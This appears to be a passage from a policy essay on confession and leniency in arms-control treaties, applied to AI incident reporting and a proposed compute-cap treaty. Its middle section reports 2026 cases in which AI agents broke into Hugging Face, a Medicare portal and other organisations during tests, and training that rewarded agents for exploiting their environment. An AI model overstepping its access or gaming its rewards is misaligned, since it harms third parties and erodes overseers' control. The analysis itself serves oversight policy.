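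In June Syria corrected the old declaration. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage sites, according to a UN official's briefing to the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July, and its inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs in August. By October the government had handed over more than 100,000 documents and was holding 18 suspects, according to Arab News (*Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

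The managerial school's account fits this government, which wants to comply but lacks the means. The OPCW has therefore listed the equipment and training it needs, and other countries are supplying some of them. The government's control is also imperfect. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that he doubts the declaration will ever be completely accurate (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

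Syria comes closest of these cases to a controlled comparison, because the treaty and the weapons stayed the same while the government changed. The OPCW spent a decade discussing the declaration with Assad's officials and resolved only 7 of 26 issues. His successors corrected it within 18 months. They had no use for weapons that Assad had turned on his opponents, and disclosure disgraced him rather than them. Sites also became easier to reach once most of the fighting had ended, so the new government's willingness to disclose does not explain the whole difference.

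### South Korea's confession to the IAEA

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that some of its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier, without the government's knowledge. South Korea's safeguards agreement had required it to report such work. The IAEA's first public statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute (2004), mentioned only these experiments. Inspectors soon established that scientists had also separated a little plutonium in 1982 and that South Korea had used three undeclared facilities.

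South Korean scientists enriched some uranium to 77 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, but they made only milligrams of enriched uranium, and a bomb takes many kilograms. South Korea had ended its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure.

South Korea disclosed its secret nuclear work when inspectors were likely to discover it. In February 2004 it had brought into force an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA access to more places and more information about research. People familiar with the investigation said that South Korean researchers had earlier tried to block inspections and cover up evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea*. Voice of America reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, expected similar cases to emerge as more countries accepted the wider inspections.

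The penalty South Korea feared was referral to the Security Council, which could impose sanctions. A diplomat said that the United States might push for referral as a precedent for taking action against Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). South Korea lobbied hard against it. On 26 November the IAEA's Board of Governors called the failure to report a matter "of serious concern" but did not refer the case. Its conclusion, published by the IAEA (2004), gave four considerations in South Korea's favour:

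- The quantities of nuclear material were not significant.
- There was no indication that the experiments had continued.
- South Korea had taken corrective action.
- It had cooperated actively with the inspectors.

The Board also avoided the word "non-compliance". Under the agency's statute, a finding of non-compliance should lead to a report to the Security Council.

Critics saw favouritism towards an American ally. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) criticises ElBaradei's report for not addressing whether the experiments had a military purpose. It also suggests a tactical reason for the leniency, since European governments were using the threat of referral in talks with Iran that same month. The Board's stated reasons are defensible on their own, because Iran's hidden facilities were much larger. But another government considering disclosure could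 not tell from the outcome how much of the leniency was due to South Korea's coming forward and how much to the small quantities or its alliances.

The Board also decided on leniency only after South Korea had confessed. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority announces the reduced penalty beforehand, which persuades violators to come forward. The leniency may have encouraged later confessions elsewhere, but it could not have caused South Korea's unless officials in Seoul had guessed what the Board would do.

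### What had changed before each disclosure

| Case | Reporting duty | Penalty threatened | What was hidden | What came before disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia, 1992 | Yearly declarations, agreed in 1986 | Almost none | A large biological weapons programme | A defection, then the end of the Soviet Union | Foreign visits, which soon stopped |
| Iraq, 1995 | Full disclosure to UN inspectors | Continued oil embargo, air strikes | Biological weapons and other programmes | UNSCOM's accounting, then Kamel's defection | Sanctions continued |
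| South Africa, 1993 | Declaration of nuclear material, not of past weapons | None for the past programme | Six dismantled bombs | Abandonment, then questions about uranium | Inspections, no penalty |
| Libya, 2003 | Nuclear safeguards declarations | Sanctions, possible attack | Centrifuges, a bomb design, mustard gas | Secret talks and a seized shipment | Most US sanctions lifted |
| Syria under Assad, 2013 | Full chemical declaration | American airstrikes | A large chemical arsenal | The Ghouta attack | Airstrikes averted, part of the arsenal kept |
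| Syria's new government, 2025–26 | The same declaration | Continued loss of voting rights | Weapons Assad had kept | Assad's overthrow | Voting rights restored |
| South Korea, 2004 | Nuclear safeguards declarations | Referral to the Security Council | Small nuclear experiments | Wider inspection rights | No referral |

None of these governments volunteered a programme that it still valued and that outsiders knew nothing about. In some cases the government had abandoned the programme or been replaced by one that didn't want it. In others, somebody had exposed the programme or was about to. Both probably happened in Libya. Assad came closest to disclosing weapons he still wanted, in 2013, under threat of attack.

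Most of the disclosures were also partial, as the model predicts for a government that can decide separately whether to disclose each thing it has hidden. Such a government will declare the factory that inspectors are about to visit but not the shells buried in the desert. A treaty body therefore still needs inspectors after it receives a confession.

Disclosure was also easier when there was someone else to blame. Yeltsin could blame the Soviet leadership, Iraq blamed Kamel, South Korea blamed its scientists, and Syria's new government blames Assad. Some of these explanations are true and others are doubtful, but all reduce k, the private loss from confessing. An inspectorate that wants confessions might do well to accept a face-saving story about who was responsible, as long as the account of the weapons themselves is accurate.

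These patterns rest on very few cases, and in most of them several things changed at once. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because it is easy to infer that a programme had lost its value from the fact that the government gave it up. South Africa is fairly safe from this objection, because it dismantled its bombs before disclosing them, but nobody knows how much Gaddafi valued Libya's centrifuges.

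In all six cases, something about the programme eventually came out. The list therefore leaves out programmes that states closed without being discovered and those that are still secret. Exposure also doesn't always lead to confession. In 1992 the IAEA found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to inspect two suspicious sites. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

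None of the six programmes could have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons when it hid its biological ones, and its rivals could have retaliated however it used them. The other five states were far weaker than the governments that might have punished them. States still hid these programmes until circumstances changed, so they would presumably be even more reluctant to disclose a more valuable one. There might also be less physical evidence, since an AI developer can delete a model in minutes, whereas growth media and buried barrels survive for years.

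## How AI developers and governments report AI failures now

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got into other organisations' computers without permission. In one case the developer knew for about a month before telling the victim. The rules on reporting such failures are new, and they differ widely in how they treat a developer that stays silent.

| System | Who reports | What they report | Penalty for staying silent |
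|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that volunteer | How they manage risks | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models sold in the EU | Serious incidents | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
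| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Serious incidents, not yet defined | None announced |

### Voluntary reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to publish reports on an OECD website about how they follow the code. They answer 39 questions on subjects such as testing, security and incident handling. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, OECD staff check that an organisation has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The website lists organisations that report, but does not certify that they comply with the code.

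The framework is non-punitive, but it is a poor test of whether reporting without penalties encourages developers to disclose failures honestly. Its questions are mostly about an organisation's practices, so a developer could answer all of them without admitting any failures.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first round of reports. The study, done for two American policy organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with designers of the framework, developers and campaigners. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

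The reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which an organisation can later change or delete. More uniform questions would help comparison, but Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may oppose them if the answers would show them lagging behind rivals.

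Most answers were also hard to verify. Organisations rarely separated what they already did from what they planned to do, and they described safety tests without giving error rates or scores. Some developers of the largest models were vague about how their policies worked in practice, although they had the staff to answer in detail. The answers were hard to verify partly because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something.

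Bogen and colleagues recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the opinions they collected may not represent the industry. Their findings on comparability and verification are better supported because those findings are based largely on the reports themselves. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, though the findings are hardly favorable to large developers.

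Few organisations have joined since the first round. The total had risen by one, to 25, by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. That month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version to attract smaller companies. About half of the survey respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, so unfamiliarity probably explains some of the low turnout. The framework also offers organisations little for reporting beyond a possible gain in reputation.

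### Legal duties in Europe and California

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, the code gives it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

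The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. It can penalise both a failure to report and the safety lapse that led to the incident. A developer that reports promptly therefore avoids the first violation but may help the Commission prove the second. Under the Act, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a violation when it sets the fine, but the Act does not guarantee a reduction for a developer that reports itself.

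California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is closer to an amnesty because it penalises large developers for failing to report a critical safety incident but sets no penalty for the incident itself. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, which makes filing one less embarrassing. A report could still expose a developer to a penalty by revealing that it broke its own published safety framework.

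California's $1 million penalty for not reporting is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, because the law counts a developer as large only if that revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer that expected to lose a major customer by reporting a failure would do better to risk the penalty.

Both laws also leave gaps. Most incidents on California's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The list includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer may not have to report failures of its newest, and possibly most dangerous, model while still testing it. For that reason, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model most involved in the year's best-known incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI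 says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

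Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the weekend of the intrusion. For most of that time, OpenAI does not seem to have known it was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk by the company, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

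OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed and failed to act on. The dates don't show whether staff misjudged the danger or someone decided the tests were too valuable to interrupt.

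OpenAI disclosed the warnings in a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and admitted there that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either fact, so the report is some evidence of candour. But OpenAI published it under pressure. Executives at other AI companies had demanded more information in July, and OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

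Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

OpenAI's admission of responsibility is weaker evidence of candour than the details it gave later, because Hugging Face had already announced and reported the attack, and OpenAI could expect somebody to trace the agents back to it. In the enforcement model, p was high and the company had little to gain from silence.

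### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much less likely to be found out in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), one of its agents researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team reviewed old test and training runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records.

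No law required OpenAI to send the email. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later agreed with Australian MPs that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The email is the best evidence among the 2026 incidents that a developer will admit a mistake the victim has not noticed.

OpenAI did face outside pressure, though. It found the Medicare incident in a search it began because of the Hugging Face breach, and it has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Once it had told some of them, the others could have learned of the problem from the press. Many employees must also have known. The company may have disclosed the incidents on principle, or because it expected them to become public anyway.

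The delay is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI waited about 29 days after recording the incident to report it, and said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email. Altman may not have known about the breach by then, or may have chosen not to mention it.

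To tell the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into one of its systems, OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, reports that staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and that it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Security researchers routinely report flaws to such addresses, so OpenAI may have been following ordinary practice, though this was also a discreet way to disclose the break-in.

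Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. What happened to OpenAI may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

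| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who made it public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 2026 | Warning signs from late May, responsibility by 21 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Public demands for details, technical report in August |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister in September | Parliamentary hearing, apology, plans for a reporting law |
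| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Anthropic on 30 July | Questions at the Australian hearing |

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach, so it does not appear to have started as a penalty for the summer's disclosures.

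All three incidents were accidents, more like a pilot's wrong turn than a secret weapons programme. Neither company wanted its agents to break in, and neither gave up anything valuable by disclosing that they had, so V was close to zero. Both companies also sell to the public, employ people who can talk to journalists, and face legislators who can summon them to a hearing. A government that deliberately breached a treaty would want to continue the forbidden project and could silence many of the people who knew about it. The incidents therefore support non-punitive reporting for mistakes, but they are weak evidence about deliberate breaches by states.

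### Australia's move towards leniency

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents. A company that expects to disclose its own accidents gains if its rivals have to do the same, and supporting a law that does not yet exist requires little of any company.

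On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach, but did not publish the findings. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Until such a law exists, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose failures, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* points out.

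The Australian government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI will probably not face a penalty. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

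A company may risk little by staying silent, though, because an incident inside its own test environment can be very hard for anyone else to detect. In October, an Australian parliamentary committee with members from both main parties recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts would raise p if the companies let them see the relevant records.

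A reporting deadline is also weak if it starts when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, and was later spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records for others. A company could save that money and avoid the duty to report by not looking. Kaplow and Shavell raised this problem about firms that don't know they have broken a rule. The committee recommended requiring developers to track incidents as well as report them, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. This would reduce the problem.

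### The US–China incident channel

An AI accident can also cross the border between rival powers. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion. Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

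The United States and China had still not said what counts as an incident or who on each side would answer an alert when their presidents prepared to meet again in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not explain what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent emphasised a different result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

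The channel offers no aid and carries no penalty, but a government might still use it to avoid retaliation. For example, an American company's AI agent might accidentally enter the computers of a Chinese power network. If China discovers this on its own, it may mistake the intrusion for an attack.

In an invented example, a mistaken response would do the United States 100 units of harm, while reporting the accident would do 20 through embarrassment and lost secrets. If China has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the intrusion, silence does 50 units of harm on average, so the United States should report it. If the chance is only 10 per cent, silence does 10 units of harm on average, so it is better off saying nothing. Governments are therefore most likely to use the channel to report accidents that the other side would have noticed anyway. Those reports could still prevent a war, but they would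 add little to what each government knows about the other's failures.

China would also have to believe the report. A government that had deliberately sent an agent into a rival's network could use the channel to report the intrusion as an accident. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could publish a technical report and invite outside reviewers to examine its agents' behaviour. A government would be reluctant to give a rival similar access to an unreleased model because of the transparency–security trade-off.

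Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the United States and China could share incidents, both would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious ones. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Under such rules, a company's report to its own government could end up with a foreign rival. Companies that expected this would have another reason to keep quiet, unless the two governments agreed on how to protect the information.

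## How an AI treaty could treat a confessed breach

The US–China channel is for reporting accidents and doesn't limit AI development, but several researchers have proposed treaties that would. The most detailed draft has many rules for catching violators but none that treats a violator better for confessing.

### A cap on training compute

Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total, called training compute, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. It is easier to measure than capability, so many proposals would cap it or require oversight above a certain level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference.

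The example here uses a cap of 10²⁴ operations, taken from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The cap is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. By the paper's figures, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it in just over a day.

In version A, a laboratory exceeds the cap by mistake. It trains a model with 9 × 10²³ operations but forgets to count another 2 × 10²³ from the trial runs it used to choose the settings. Its government finds the error in an audit a month later.

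In version B, a government secretly runs 10,000 chips in an undeclared data centre on a military base. It intends to train a model far above the cap.

Mistakes like the one in version A could be fairly common. The draft's definition of training includes large trial runs, but does not make clear whether a laboratory must add their compute to the main run's total. The cap may also change. As developers find more efficient methods, the same compute produces a more capable model, so some researchers want to revise thresholds every few months. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately for 30 days in an emergency, which might put a laboratory over the cap in the middle of a run.

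### What the proposals would do about a breach

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Under their draft, each government would register every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, within 120 days. A laboratory planning a run of more than 10²² operations would have to submit its code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing.

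If a government discovers a run above the limit, it must report the run and halt it. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware. The Council has the same options whether the government confessed or was caught.

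The draft also presumes bad intent. Unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and credible evidence of that aim can justify an attack. In version A, the government's own report could supply that evidence. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and would have to stop once the activity had stopped, so a government that had already halted the run should be fairly safe. But a government caught in version B could also end an attack by shutting down its data centre, so the safeguard gives governments little reason to confess.

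The draft allows these responses but does not require them, so the Council could choose to be lenient. A government deciding whether to confess would have to guess at the response, as South Korea did. The Council also acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The main threat to each would be action the other took on its own.

Other proposals concentrate on detection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have governments report where their AI chips are, and would send inspectors to count a random sample. They want checks that make it difficult to lie in these reports, but do not cover enforcement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation,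 as in nuclear non-proliferation.

Scholefield and colleagues propose audits by a network of government AI safety institutes, which could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. A laboratory that expects a pause has a reason not to disclose failures, even though a pause is not a formal punishment.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, suggest that a treaty violator could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. Rebuilding trust would be hard, because discovering one secret data centre would make the other parties wonder how many more there were. A government that confessed could offer the same inspections, and would probably be easier to believe if it came forward before anyone suspected it.

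### Comparing the two versions

With the private cost k included, the earlier condition for confessing becomes

r + k + V ≤ p(s + V)

The left side is the cost of confessing, and the right side is the average cost of silence.

The table uses invented numbers. The full penalty is 100, the chance of detection is 0.3 and the private cost is 10. The value of continuing, V, is 5 in version A and 200 in version B. It is low in version A because a run near the cap is cheap. Such a run would take 1,000 H100s about 12 days and cost less than $1 million at $3 per chip per hour.

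| Rule | A: cost of confessing | A: cost of silence | B: cost of confessing | B: cost of silence | Who confesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for all | 115 | 31.5 | 310 | 90 | Neither |
| No penalty for prompt reports of mistakes | 15 | 31.5 | 310 | 90 | A |
| Penalty of 20 for the breach and 100 for hiding it | 35 | 37.5 | 230 | 96 | A, narrowly |
| Amnesty on joining, with lawful use allowed | 115 | 31.5 | 60 | 90 | B |
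| Protection for insiders (p = 0.5) | 115 | 52.5 | 310 | 150 | Neither |
| Confidential reports (k = 2) | 107 | 31.5 | 302 | 90 | Neither |
| Better verification (p = 0.74) | 115 | 78 | 310 | 222 | Neither |
| Better verification and a standing amnesty | 15 | 78 | 210 | 222 | Both |

When the penalty is the same whether or not a violator confesses, the violator is worse off confessing than staying silent, however good the inspectors are. Better verification catches more violators, but it leads them to confess only if the treaty is also more lenient toward those who do.

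### No penalty for prompt reports of mistakes

In version A, removing the penalty for an honest mistake is enough to produce a report. The exemption would have to cover the laboratory as well as its government. If national law punished the laboratory heavily, its staff might hide the error, and the government would have nothing to report.

The obvious abuse is to call a deliberate breach a mistake. Suppose the government in version B learns that inspectors suspect its military base, which raises the chance of detection to 0.9. Its expected loss from staying silent is now 270. If it can claim that officials forgot to register the building, it escapes the penalty and loses only 210. A government that expects to have this excuse will also be more willing to start the programme.

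Intent is hard to prove, so the treaty should rely on facts that inspectors can check. For example, it could exempt a run from penalties only if it met all of these conditions:

- The run took place in a registered data centre.
- It exceeded the cap by no more than 50 per cent.
- The government reported it within 14 days of discovering it.
- The same laboratory had not made a similar mistake in the previous few years.

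The exact figures would need negotiation, but the run in version A would qualify if the government reported it promptly. The data centre in version B would not, because a government would not overlook 10,000 chips. Without the limit on repeat mistakes, a government could present a long programme as a series of small errors. The draft's presumption of bad intent would be more reasonable if it applied only to large undeclared sites.

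### A heavier penalty for hiding than for the breach

A treaty could instead set a modest penalty for exceeding the cap and a much larger one for concealing the breach. With penalties of 20 and 100, the government in version A narrowly prefers to report. The government in version B would report only if the total penalty for a hidden breach were at least 567, which a treaty body would struggle to impose on a major power.

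Concealment can be easier to prove than forbidden training, which is one advantage of this design. If a government refuses to admit inspectors, the other parties can see the refusal, even if they never learn what the chips were used for. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make non-cooperation itself a violation.

A rival could exploit this by demanding access to a country's most sensitive military sites, expecting it to refuse and incur the penalty. Scher and colleagues limit this risk by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, requiring the Council's approval for each and letting both sides approve the inspectors. These protections also help violators. The Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own secret data centre.

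The penalty for hiding must also depend on what the government knew. A government that had not found the laboratory's error would be concealing nothing, and penalising it could treat incompetence as dishonesty. But if the duty to report starts only when officials discover a breach, they may avoid looking, as AI companies can under some incident-reporting laws. Requiring governments to audit large runs would reduce this risk, because a government that had not done the audit would be in breach whether or not it knew about the run.

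A government that has already hidden a breach for a year faces the larger penalty for concealment even if it confesses now, which gives it a reason to keep hiding the breach. The treaty could increase this penalty over time but cancel most of it if the government confesses before inspectors suspect the site.

### An amnesty for declarations on joining

Some governments may already have secret data centres when they join the treaty. Building them beforehand would not have broken the treaty, but governments might still fear that declaring them would lead to suspicion or demands to hand over the chips. An amnesty period would let them declare what they have without penalty.

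The draft's 120-day deadline for registering chips could serve this purpose, although the draft offers no forgiveness for anything a government did earlier. The draft also makes declaration more attractive by letting owners keep registered chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, as long as inspectors can monitor them. A government that declares a data centre therefore loses only the value of forbidden training.

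Suppose that 150 of the 200 units of value in version B come from permitted work. If the government declares the site, it loses 60 units, 50 from lost training and 10 in private costs. If it hides the site, it loses 90 on average, because if caught it pays the penalty of 100 and may have to give up the chips. It therefore declares the data centre. This is the only rule in the table that produces a confession in version B without better detection, and it works because the government keeps most of what it wanted.

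It would not work if the government wanted the data centre mainly to train a model that could dominate its rivals. If only 50 of the 200 came from permitted work, the government would lose 160 by declaring the data centre.

Companies and individuals would need an amnesty too. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, in breach of American export controls. Owners of these chips may hide them from a treaty body that shares information with the United States. The draft suggests that governments could buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites. Paying for smuggled chips would uncover more of them, but it would also reward the smugglers, and American officials might object.

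If governments know in advance that an amnesty will let them keep every chip they declare, they may race to buy more before the treaty starts. They can also declare the buildings that foreign intelligence services already know about and hide others, as Assad did with Syria's chemical weapons. The treaty body would have to keep inspecting after the deadline. It would also have to refuse to extend the deadline, because a government that expects a second amnesty can wait for it instead of declaring during the first.

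### Protection for insiders

A government acting alone has no partner that might confess first, but its staff and suppliers can report it. A large data centre needs construction workers, cooling engineers, hardware suppliers and researchers. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for finding foreign clusters of more than 16 chips, whereas satellites and electricity records work well only for clusters of about 10,000 chips or more.

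The draft treaty protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report a violation in good faith, along with their families. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for it, and confidentiality agreements cannot stop them from reporting. Other countries must offer them asylum and safe travel. Mistreating a whistleblower also breaches the treaty.

To see how this could raise p, suppose 180 people know about the data centre in version B, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one will report it. If protection doubles each person's chance, the total rises to about 51 per cent. The government could respond by telling only 45 people what the building is for, which would reduce the total to about 17 per cent even with protection. It could tell fewer people still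 if AI systems took over some of the research.

Baker and colleagues are cautious about whistleblower programmes for this reason. They consider the programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

The draft protects every honest informant equally, so it gives no added incentive to confess first. It also leaves unclear whether someone who helped run the secret project would escape punishment for that work. A treaty could encourage participants and suppliers to come forward quickly by giving full immunity and a reward to the first one who brought new evidence, and less to those who came later. A company that had installed the project's cooling system would then worry that the chip supplier might report first. Scher and colleagues left financial rewards out of the draft, noting that they could look like paying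 citizens to betray their countries.

In version A, the same channel would let an engineer report a laboratory that was hiding its mistake. If the government had already reported the mistake, a reward would achieve nothing and might encourage staff to save up small errors. The treaty could therefore limit rewards to breaches the government had not disclosed.

Intelligence services might also misuse the asylum rules. A country could encourage a rival's best AI researchers to invent a violation, then take them in as whistleblowers to gain their technical knowledge. A neutral country could take them in instead, and an international panel could question them about the violation without asking for other technical secrets. The draft's ban on threatening whistleblowers and their relatives would still help only if the other parties found out about the threats.

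### Confidential reports to a technical body

Public embarrassment may make a government hesitate to report. If only a technical body saw the report, this private cost would fall. That alone makes no difference in the table, because the penalty is so much larger, but it could matter for a government that was nearly indifferent between confessing and staying silent. With the split penalty of 20 and 100, for example, confidentiality would reduce the cost of confessing in version A from 35 to 27, well below the 37.5 cost of staying silent.

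The draft offers much less confidentiality than this. The technical body must protect commercial and state secrets, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A report from a laboratory in either country would therefore reach the other country's government, which is probably the reader the laboratory would worry about most. The draft requires this because neither power is likely to rely on an international body's judgement of the other.

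The technical body could share different information with different readers. In version A, other laboratories need to know only that trial runs can push a project over the cap, so the body could warn them without naming the laboratory, much as NASA does with pilots' reports. The American and Chinese inspectors would need the location of the chips and proof that the run had stopped, but not necessarily the laboratory's training methods.

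Some reports would be dangerous to share. The draft asks each country to set up a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries in forbidden areas of research, such as a much more efficient way to train a model. The national agency then passes the report to an international division that includes a representative from every party. A report about a shortcut to superintelligence could therefore reveal the method to governments that had not found it. The agency could instead report only that the discovery exists and what it makes possible, and keep the method secret, but other governments would then have less reason to believe the report.

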